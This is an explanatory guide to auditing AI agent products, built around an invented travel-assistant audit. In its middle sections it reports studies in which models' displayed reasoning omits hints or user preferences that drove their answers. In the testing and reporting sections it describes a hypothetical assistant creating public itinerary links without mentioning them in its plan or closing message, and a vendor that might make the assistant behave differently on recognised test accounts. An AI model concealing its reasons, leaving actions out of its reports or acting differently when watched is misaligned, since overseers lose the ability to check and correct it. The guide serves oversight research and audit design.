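People overrely on an AI system when they accept its wrong answers. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues argued that cognitive forcing functions, which are design features that make people think before they accept an answer, can help. For example, a travel assistant could ask a traveller to choose a flight before showing its own choice. Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that explanations can also reduce overreliance. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) cites the 2023 paper for the point that people check an answer only if the effort is low enough. By this reasoning, a link to the client's email is useful because opening it takes seconds, while searching an inbox may take minutes.

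Later experiments have tested explanations written by language models and measured people's judgments of right and wrong answers separately. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, which newer models have since replaced. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and saw one of five kinds of explanation. The *d*′ values here are calculated from the published rates, with rejections of wrong answers as hits and rejections of right answers as false alarms.

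| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.2 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.6 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.4 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.4 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.5 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided explanation improves their judgment. Their results for the full reasoning are more favorable than that, since it raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The results for the one-sided argument fit their conclusion better, because people who read it accepted more of both right and wrong answers. People who read the two-sided explanation accepted wrong answers least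 often, at a rate about 7 points below that of people given no explanation. But each rate is based on only about 100 judgments, so the margin of error on that difference is roughly 14 points either way.

The participants could rarely solve the problems themselves. Users of a travel assistant are better able to catch an error because they know when their meeting is. An explanation can help them just by stating the meeting time the assistant relied on.

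People's ratings were a poor guide to how useful the explanations were. They rated the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 57% for the full reasoning, even though a different model had written the argument after the AI had answered. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% accepted and 67% judged correctly when they didn't.

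Lim and colleagues found a similar mismatch when 50 people looked for planted errors in six formats of reasoning. The most popular format stated a plan and then carried it out. With it, participants located 57% of the errors and raised false alarms on 19% of the correct examples, compared with 95% and 8% for plain step-by-step reasoning. Each person checked only one example in each format, so a few people account for the difference in false alarms. Participants also saw the same problem in all six formats, so they could have carried what they learned from one to the next. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) similarly found that higher trust and agreement went with detecting fewer reasoning errors.

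### Does displayed reasoning reflect what drove the answer?

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and products often show users some version of it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model's internal computation, the raw reasoning text, a processed version such as a summary, and the explanation in the interface. Each step from one to the next can lose or distort information. For example, a summary might omit a passage expressing uncertainty about the meeting time. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users summaries instead of the raw text, according to Palod and colleagues.

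Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. To test this, they can add a hint to a question and check whether a model that changes its answer to match the hint also mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models this way, meaning models that their developers publish for others to run. Some hints attributed a particular wrong answer to a Stanford professor, and others attributed it to the model's own earlier response. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases.

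The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Among hint types, the rate was lowest for hints about the model's own earlier answer, at 35.5%. These rates depend on the method. A second automated classifier put the average at 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% here but 39% in a 2025 study with less explicit hints. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate in that study was 25%.

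Users who see only the final answer would learn much less. In a cruder keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment. But part of the gap may simply reflect the prompt, which asked for a single choice and gave the models little reason to discuss the hint in the answer.

An agent often learns its user's preferences from a file or memory store instead of the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models...*, gave 15 open-weight models identical information about a user's preference, either in the user's message or in a software tool's output. When answers followed the preference, every model was less likely to mention in its reasoning that it had decided to do so if the information came from the tool. The same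 was true if the model had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails. Asking models to name their sources narrowed the gap between messages and tools in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models mentioned the decision less often when the information came from the user's message.

That study covered political, ethical and similar preferences, not travel, but its result is still a reason to doubt that the assistant's reasoning will always mention a stored note about morning flights when the note affects a search. Neither study tested the leading closed models of late 2026, so auditors can't apply their rates to those models.

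Even faithful reasoning would not be enough for error checking. Li and colleagues had three OpenAI models grade another model's analyses of software vulnerabilities. The graders saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, but gave the right grade only 42% of the time. Marking every analysis "correct" would have been right 53% of the time.

An unfaithful explanation can still help if it contains a fact that the user can check. The traveller who reads "the client's email gives the time as 11:00" can catch the mistake even if the assistant chose that flight for another reason. Unfaithfulness does most harm in the assistant's stated reason for its choice, because the user cannot check that independently.

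### How to test an explanation

Auditors should score an explanation by whether it helps users accept right results and reject wrong ones. Users' ratings of its clarity or helpfulness are worth collecting, but they belong in a separate column.

For the travel assistant, the auditors prepare two versions of the same finished trip, both with a flight that lands at 9:40. Half of the participants see a calendar with the meeting at 11:00, so the booking is right, and the other half see one with the meeting at 9:00, so it is wrong. The auditors randomly assign people in each half to one of several displays and ask whether they accept the booking. The product should generate the explanations, and the auditors should leave in any false ticks or missing assumptions, because handwritten explanations may be better than any the product can generate.

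Invented results might look like this:

| Display | Right bookings accepted | Wrong bookings accepted | *d*′ | Users' rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking details only | 80% | 60% | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| Details and reasons | 92% | 78% | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Details, evidence and assumptions | 84% | 40% | 1.2 | 3.8 |

The reasons made people more willing to accept any booking but didn't help them tell correct bookings from wrong ones. Auditors relying on a satisfaction survey would have chosen that display. To distinguish 60% from 40% reliably, the auditors need nearly 100 people to judge a wrong booking with each display. They should also record how long people take and how confident they are, particularly the confidence of people who accepted a wrong booking.

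Testing one trip is not enough to decide how much detail a product should show. The auditors should repeat the test with a cheap, changeable hotel booking and an expensive, non-refundable flight, and with people who know the route and people who don't. If the assumptions help only people who don't know the route, for instance, the product could shorten them for those who do.

Auditors need to separately test an assistant's claims about what would have changed its choice, because those claims may be wrong. To test a claim that it would have booked the 7:50 arrival for a meeting before 10:30, they can run the request several times with a 10:00 meeting. They can also ask participants to predict what the assistant will choose when a fare or meeting time changes. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses a similar method, in which a second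 model makes the predictions from the first model's answer and reasoning. If participants who have read the explanation predict no better than those who haven't, the explanation hasn't helped them understand how the assistant chooses.

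## How to structure a complete audit

Auditors can combine expert inspection, experiments and minimum requirements in a single audit, and grade the evidence for each claim by how they obtained it. The stop button is the example for each grade. The travel assistant audit that follows and its results are invented, but figures from named works are real.

| Grade | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stated | The company says so | A help page says that users can stop the assistant at any time |
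| 2. Visible | Evaluators find the control | All four evaluators find the button, on the web and on a phone |
| 3. Working | The control works in tests | No new action begins in 300 trials |
| 4. Effective | Users succeed with it | Most users press it in time when the assistant picks a late flight |

An audit grades each claim separately instead of giving the whole product one grade. Zhu and Cai treat research on agents the same way. They accept a product's release as evidence that an interface exists, but not that it is reliable.

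Auditors also need a way to record what they couldn't test. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) describes a prototype auditor that separates confirmed findings, reproducible risks, unknowns and checks that don't apply. Without the last two categories, a blank in the results could mean either that there was no problem or that nobody checked for one.

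### Setting the scope

Accessibility auditors have dealt with many of these problems for years. They check websites and apps against one requirement at a time, such as whether every control can be operated from the keyboard. *WCAG Evaluation Methodology (WCAG-EM) 2.0* (2026), from the web standards body W3C, gives them five steps: define the scope, explore the product, choose a sample, evaluate it and report.

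Under the scope rule, a company can't leave out awkward parts of what it submits. If the travel assistant's vendor asks for an audit of "changing a trip", the audit covers the payment, the email to the client, any helper agents and the memory page.

The auditors decide to audit changing and cancelling trips in version 4.2 of the web and phone apps, with default settings. They choose three user groups: people who travel for work every month, first-time users, and people who use screen readers. They will also check what the client and the hotel receive.

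### Listing every action

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) adapts audit methods from aerospace, medicine and finance for companies that examine their own AI systems. Early in its process, auditors begin a failure modes and effects analysis, which lists the ways a system could fail and the consequences of each. For an agent, it is natural to organise this list by action.

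The vendor's documents name 22 actions, 13 of which change something. Part of the list looks like this:

| Action | Worst plausible result | Impact | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a calendar entry | The user misses a meeting | Medium | Reversible |
| Change hotel dates | The user has no room | Medium | Reversible while the old nights are free |
| Cancel a flight | The user has no way to travel | High | Compensable once the airline resells the seat |
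| Email someone outside the company | A client learns something confidential | High | Irreversible once sent |
| Store a preference | The user pays more for later flights | Medium | Reversible until the assistant uses it |
| Share an itinerary by public link | Strangers see a passport number | High | Irreversible once someone opens it |

The last action was missing from the vendor's documents. The auditors found it because they followed W3C's advice to add a random sample one-tenth the size of their chosen sample. They had written 40 tasks to cover every documented action, and they drew four more at random from real requests that the vendor had stripped of personal details. One of the four was a request to share a trip with a colleague, and the assistant created a link that anyone could open. Finding an undocumented action meant that the chosen sample was not representative, so the auditors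 wrote six more tasks about sharing, for a total of 50.

Each task runs from the first request to the final confirmation and includes common detours, such as a user refusing an approval prompt.

### Writing the pass conditions

The auditors write down what counts as a pass before they run any tests, so that they can't change the criteria after seeing the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for audits of the leading AI companies, and also recommends that auditors choose their own measures instead of confirming the ones a company prefers.

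| Question | Pass condition | Test | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The plan names every high-impact action before the first one runs, and editing a step changes what the assistant does | 300 complete runs; pairs of plans that differ in one step | Runs with an unnamed action; effect of the edit |
| Steering | No new action begins after a stop; at least 80% of users refuse a bad request and at most 10% refuse a good one | 300 stops at different moments; user study | Actions begun after a stop; refusal rates |
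| Disclosure | The assistant reports every high-impact action correctly within a minute | The same 300 complete runs, compared with the log and outside records | Actions left out, misreported or reported late |
| Memory | A deleted fact has no effect after the vendor's stated delay | 60 planted facts in paired accounts | Facts that return; change in the flights offered |
| Reversal | Undo restores everything it promises to restore and names what it can't | 60 runs with a planted error | Broken promises; false statements; worst remaining cost |
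| Explanation | Users catch more wrong bookings with the explanation and reject no more right ones | Random assignment to two displays | Rejection rates and *d*′ for each display |

The thresholds are judgments. Raji and colleagues point out that engineers will ask how good is good enough, and that safety engineering usually defines a tolerable level of risk. No standard yet defines that level for refusing an agent's bad requests, so the auditors must explain why they chose 80%.

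### Inspecting with a standard form

*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), published in October, includes a form that auditors can adapt. The form covers feedback features, such as the thumbs-down button and the short questionnaire that follows it. These features matter for oversight because users often rely on them to tell the company about a mistake. Eight of the 40 products and features the researchers inspected had no feedback features.

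The form has 11 principles, including an obvious starting point, clear wording, user control and visible system status. Each principle comes with guiding questions, such as whether it is clear what information will go to the company along with the feedback. The evaluator gives one of four ratings, from "very well" to "very poorly", and notes issues, good points and recommendations. The researchers left out a middle rating so that evaluators had to choose a positive or negative one. Twenty-four eBay employees from design, engineering, law, privacy and other fields used the form, each on three products.

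It needs two changes for an agent. The eBay evaluators watched recordings of someone else using each feature, which is no way to find out whether a stop button works. The auditors of the travel assistant operate it themselves. They also add columns for severity and evidence. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026), which describes a method for evaluating agents, requires evidence for every score, such as a particular action or the absence of one. Two completed rows might read:

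| Principle and question | Rating | Issue | Evidence | Severity (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User control: can the user stop halfway? | Somewhat poorly | The button works, but the screen doesn't say that the old flight is already gone | Recording 7; log entry 14 | 3 |
| System status: can the user see who has access to the itinerary? | Very poorly | The screen doesn't mention the public link | Recording 12; link opened on another computer | 4 |

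Four evaluators complete the form separately before they compare results. They find every control the vendor advertises, so each of those controls reaches grade 2.

### Running the tests

The auditors run each of the 50 tasks six times. In three of the 300 runs, the assistant creates a public link to an itinerary that contains a passport number and doesn't mention the link in its plan or closing message. The other tests go well. Edits to the plan take effect, no new action begins after any of the 300 stops, none of the 60 deleted facts returns, and undo works as promised.

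**Checking an automated judge.** The 300 closing messages contain about 1,500 claims, so the auditors have a language model compare them with the log. It accepts 1,350 and flags 150. People then check a random sample of 100 accepted claims and 50 flagged ones without seeing the model's verdicts. They find that six of the accepted claims and 40 of the flagged ones are false.

| Model's verdict | Claims | False in the sample | Estimated false claims |
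|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 1,350 | 6 of 100 | 81 |
| Flagged | 150 | 40 of 50 | 120 |

The judge model catches only about 120 of an estimated 201 false claims, or 60%, although about 94% of the claims it accepts are true. Most of the false claims concern minor details, such as how many hotels the assistant compared. The auditors can't rely on the judge for anything important, so they check every claim about a high-impact action by hand and find no false ones.

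A judge can also be more accurate on some kinds of cases than on others. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) reports on a set of rules for spotting agents with more permissions than they need. The rules had an overall F1 of 0.654 (F1 runs from 0 to 1, and both misses and false alarms lower it), but the score ranged from 0.411 to 0.961 across data sources. Auditors should therefore check a judge separately on claims about payments, emails and memory.

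The people who check the judge can come to rely on it. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 auditors looked for weaknesses in shopping agents. AI help made their attacks more successful and varied, but it also made the auditors rely more on AI-written assessments and reports. The judge's rules also need updating. In *UserSWE* (2026), a test of coding agents, researchers spend about one person-day after each batch reading through the runs and adding rules for new kinds of failure.

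### What accessibility audits show about automation

In *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing*, Mishra, Karthik and colleagues (2026) tried to automate the method of checking one requirement at a time by assigning a separate AI agent to each of 40 accessibility requirements. Each agent could inspect a saved web page, press keys, operate controls and record its evidence. The researchers compared the agents' results with expert audits of 24 pages, using 250 pairs of a page and a requirement. The experts had reported a problem in 78 of those pairs.

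| Method | Reported problems found, out of 78 | Alarms that matched the experts' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 28 (36%) | 90% |
| AI model that could only look at the page | 52 (67%) | 61% |
| AI agents that could operate the page | 67 (86%) | 56% |

The difference was greatest for two requirements about using a page with the keyboard, where the agents found nine of the ten reported problems and the other two methods found none. Auditors of the travel assistant should likewise expect to find many more problems by pressing a stop button than by only looking at it.

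The low match rate partly reflects how the experts wrote their reports. When the experts didn't mention a requirement, the researchers had to assume that the page met it. Of the agents' 53 unmatched alarms, 27 looked like possible real problems that the experts hadn't listed. If all 27 were real, 78% of the agents' alarms would be correct instead of 56%. The true figure is unknown because the researchers reviewed these cases together and nobody confirmed them independently. The experts could have removed much of this uncertainty by also listing the checks each page passed, as the travel assistant's auditors do.

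Agents can repeat these checks cheaply. One full pass over the 250 combinations cost an estimated $64 in model use, and a second pass gave the same verdict 96% of the time. A judge can make the same mistake twice, though, so this consistency doesn't show that the verdicts are accurate. Only 15 of the 40 requirements had any reported problems in the sample, so the study can't show whether the agents would find violations of the other 25.

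### Studying users at the riskiest points

The auditors limit the user studies to two points: the prompt before the assistant cancels a flight, and the explanation of a finished booking.

To test the prompt, auditors show 100 people a request to cancel the wrong trip and another 100 a request to cancel the right one. Sixty-two people refuse the wrong cancellation and eight refuse the right one. The 95% interval for the wrong-trip refusal rate is about 52% to 71%, so the prompt clearly misses the 80% condition.

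The overall figure doesn't show that screen-reader users did worse. Only two of the 12 who saw the wrong cancellation refused it, compared with 60 of the other 88 people. The screen reader announced the "Cancel flight" button before the date, which none of the four evaluators had noticed. W3C strongly recommends involving people with disabilities because expert evaluation alone can miss such barriers.

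The explanation does better in a test where another 400 people each judge one finished booking. People who see the explanation reject 70% of the wrong bookings and 22% of the right ones, compared with 45% and 23% for people who don't. This gives a *d*′ of about 1.3 with the explanation and 0.6 without it.

### Rating severity

Raji and colleagues rank each risk by how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. The likelihood is hard to estimate when a failure is rare. Three public links in 300 runs give an estimated rate of 1%, but the true rate on these tasks could be from about 0.2% to 3%. The auditors therefore give the top severity rating to any irreversible, high-impact failure that the user doesn't hear about, however rarely it occurs.

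Two auditors independently rate 40 findings as serious or minor. They agree on 34: six serious and 28 minor. That is 85% agreement, but they would often agree by chance because most findings are minor. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance, then

*κ* = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>).

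Each auditor calls nine of the 40 findings serious, so *p*<sub>e</sub> = (9/40)² + (31/40)² ≈ 0.65, and *κ* ≈ (0.85 − 0.65) / 0.35 ≈ 0.57. Agreement is well above chance, but the auditors still disagree on six of the 40 findings.

The auditors go back to the evidence for the six disputed findings and record both views if they still differ. They don't average the ratings, because if one auditor thinks a missing warning is trivial (1) and the other thinks it could strand a traveller (4), a 2.5 represents neither opinion.

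### Why the average misleads

The vendor would like to advertise a single score. In the product tests, the assistant passed 99% of runs for planning, 100% for the stop button, 99% for disclosure, 100% for memory and 100% for undo, an average of 99.6%.

The product earned that score despite publishing three passport numbers during the tests. People share trips less often in ordinary use than in the tests, but even if this failure affected only one trip in 1,000, a product that handled 100,000 trips a month would expose the passport numbers of 100 travellers each month. Suppose a rival averages 90% because it often puts calendar entries in the wrong place, which users can easily fix. Ranking the two by average score would place the first product higher, even though it is more dangerous.

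With minimum conditions, the assistant passes only if it meets all six:

| Question | Result | Condition met? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Three public links missing from the plan | No | Failed in tests |
| Steering | Stop worked 300 times; 62% refused the bad request | No | Stop button: grade 3; approval prompt: failed with users |
| Disclosure | Three public links missing from the closing message | No | Failed in tests |
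| Memory | No deleted fact returned | Yes | Grade 3 |
| Reversal | Undo kept its promises | Yes | Grade 3 |
| Explanation | Users caught more wrong bookings | Yes | Grade 4 |

Accessibility standards work similarly. A page reaches a conformance level only if it meets every applicable requirement at that level, and W3C warns that aggregated scores can mislead.

A vendor could fairly object that pass-or-fail verdicts are crude, since a product whose prompt stops 79% of bad cancellations fails just like one that stops 10%. Publishing the measurement beside each verdict mostly answers this objection and lets the vendor show progress. The conditions also need to cover only serious matters, or a good product could fail over a misspelt hotel name.

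### Reporting and retesting

*Auditable Agents* (2026) sets out what a defensible verdict on an agent's action must establish: the action, its context, whether it broke a stated rule, which component was responsible, and what protects the record from tampering. For the most serious finding, the auditors write:

> When asked to share a trip with a colleague, version 4.2 created a public link to an itinerary containing a passport number. It did this in 3 of 300 runs with default settings. Neither the plan nor the closing message mentioned the link, so the assistant failed both conditions. The cause was the vendor's sharing tool, which makes links public by default. The evidence comes from the file host's access log, which the assistant cannot edit.

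Brundage and colleagues want an audit report to include the audit's scope, exclusions, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning. The company should have a chance to correct factual errors in the draft, and the auditors should record its objections. If the vendor had refused to supply the action log, the auditors would note the refusal in the report and mark the affected checks as unknown.

The vendor then makes shared links private, lists them in the plan and the closing message, and rewrites the cancellation prompt so that the date comes first. W3C suggests that a repeat evaluation keep about half of the old sample for comparison and replace the rest, so the auditors keep 25 tasks and write 25 new ones. Version 4.3 creates no public links in 300 runs and reports every link it shares. The auditors also repeat the stop, memory and undo tests, in case the repairs broke something, and find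 no new faults.

They recruit 200 new people to test the prompt. This time 84 of 100 refuse the wrong cancellation, including ten of 12 screen-reader users, and nine of 100 refuse the right one. The assistant now meets all six conditions as written. But the true refusal rate for wrong cancellations could be as low as 76%. Auditors who want to be confident that the rate exceeds 80% should apply the condition to the lower end of the confidence interval, and will need more participants or a better prompt.

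### Who should do the audit

| Auditor | Access | Cost | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal: the vendor's own staff | Code, logs, designers and unreleased versions | Staff time | They share the vendor's interests |
| Commissioned: a firm the vendor chooses and pays | Whatever the contract allows | A fee, plus the vendor's time | They may want to be hired again |
| Independent: researchers, regulators or others whom the vendor neither chooses nor pays | Often only ordinary accounts, unless the law gives them more | Someone else must pay | No client to please, though a vendor could close their accounts |

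Internal auditors can act before anyone suffers harm. Raji and colleagues note that outsiders usually examine a system after its release and can often see only its outputs, while employees can question the engineers and recommend abandoning a product. They also accept that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine, so an audit can become reputation management.

Paying an outside auditor doesn't remove the temptation to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. When the researchers changed the arrangements to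 reward accuracy, auditors reported more truthfully and the plants polluted less. Assessing an approval prompt leaves more room for judgment than measuring smoke, so the temptation to be lenient is probably at least as strong when auditing AI products.

Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's fee should never depend on the findings, and that even this is not enough if the auditor's chances of future work depend on them. They suggest looking into payment by insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy, but recommend none of these yet because there is little evidence on which works best. They also want auditors to avoid depending on one client for much of their income. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of income, which may be hard to meet in an industry with so few large companies.

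Cost limits how often anyone can do this. The same researchers estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a basic outside audit of a leading AI company's safety and security would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and a more thorough one $1 million or more. An audit of one assistant is much narrower, so it should cost less.

Companies and outsiders can also divide the work. eBay funded part of the study by Frik and colleagues, supplied two of its four authors and all the expert evaluators, and edited the manuscript to protect confidential information. The outside researchers planned and ran the user tests and kept participants' identities from eBay. The paper discloses these arrangements, so readers can take eBay's involvement into account. For the travel assistant, it would be sensible for the vendor's staff to inspect every release and for outsiders to write the pass conditions, run the user studies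 and repeat a sample of the staff's tests.

### What the audit cannot certify

The audit can't certify the whole product, because the auditors tested only a sample. W3C doesn't allow a claim that an entire website conforms from a test of selected pages, and a website is far more predictable than an agent. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take, since vendors build agents to be flexible.

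An audit can also miss rare failures. If the assistant did something disastrous once in every 200 runs on average, an audit of 300 independent runs would have about a 22% chance of missing it.

The user study covers one sitting and three groups of users, so its results may not hold for long-term use or for anyone else.

The auditors also assume that the vendor isn't deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. They consider the lowest level the best of current practice, but auditors at that level can't detect deliberate concealment. A vendor could recognise the test accounts and have the assistant behave more carefully in them. Buying some accounts anonymously makes this harder. The audit also doesn't show whether the assistant can resist attackers or complies with the law, so these need separate tests.

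The vendor may therefore say that version 4.3 met six published conditions in tests on a given date, but not that the assistant is safe or that users are in control.

### When to audit again

An audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, according to Brundage and colleagues. They propose that each conclusion name the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings, and lapse when one of them changes materially. There is no consensus yet on which changes are material. For the travel assistant, the auditors specify the following:

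| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model | All product tests, and the user studies if its errors or explanations look different |
| New tool or connected account | The action list, and the tests for every task that could use it |
| Changed default, such as longer memory or fewer prompts | The product tests and user study for the affected control |
| New wording or layout for a prompt or explanation | The user study |
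| Serious incident | The tests for the control that failed and for any other that should have caught the mistake |

A vendor may replace the model without changing the app's version number, so the auditors also run 20 short tests every day and investigate if the results shift. Changes to defaults are easy to overlook because they need no new model or tool. If the vendor made shared links public by default again, the assistant could start exposing passport numbers the same day.
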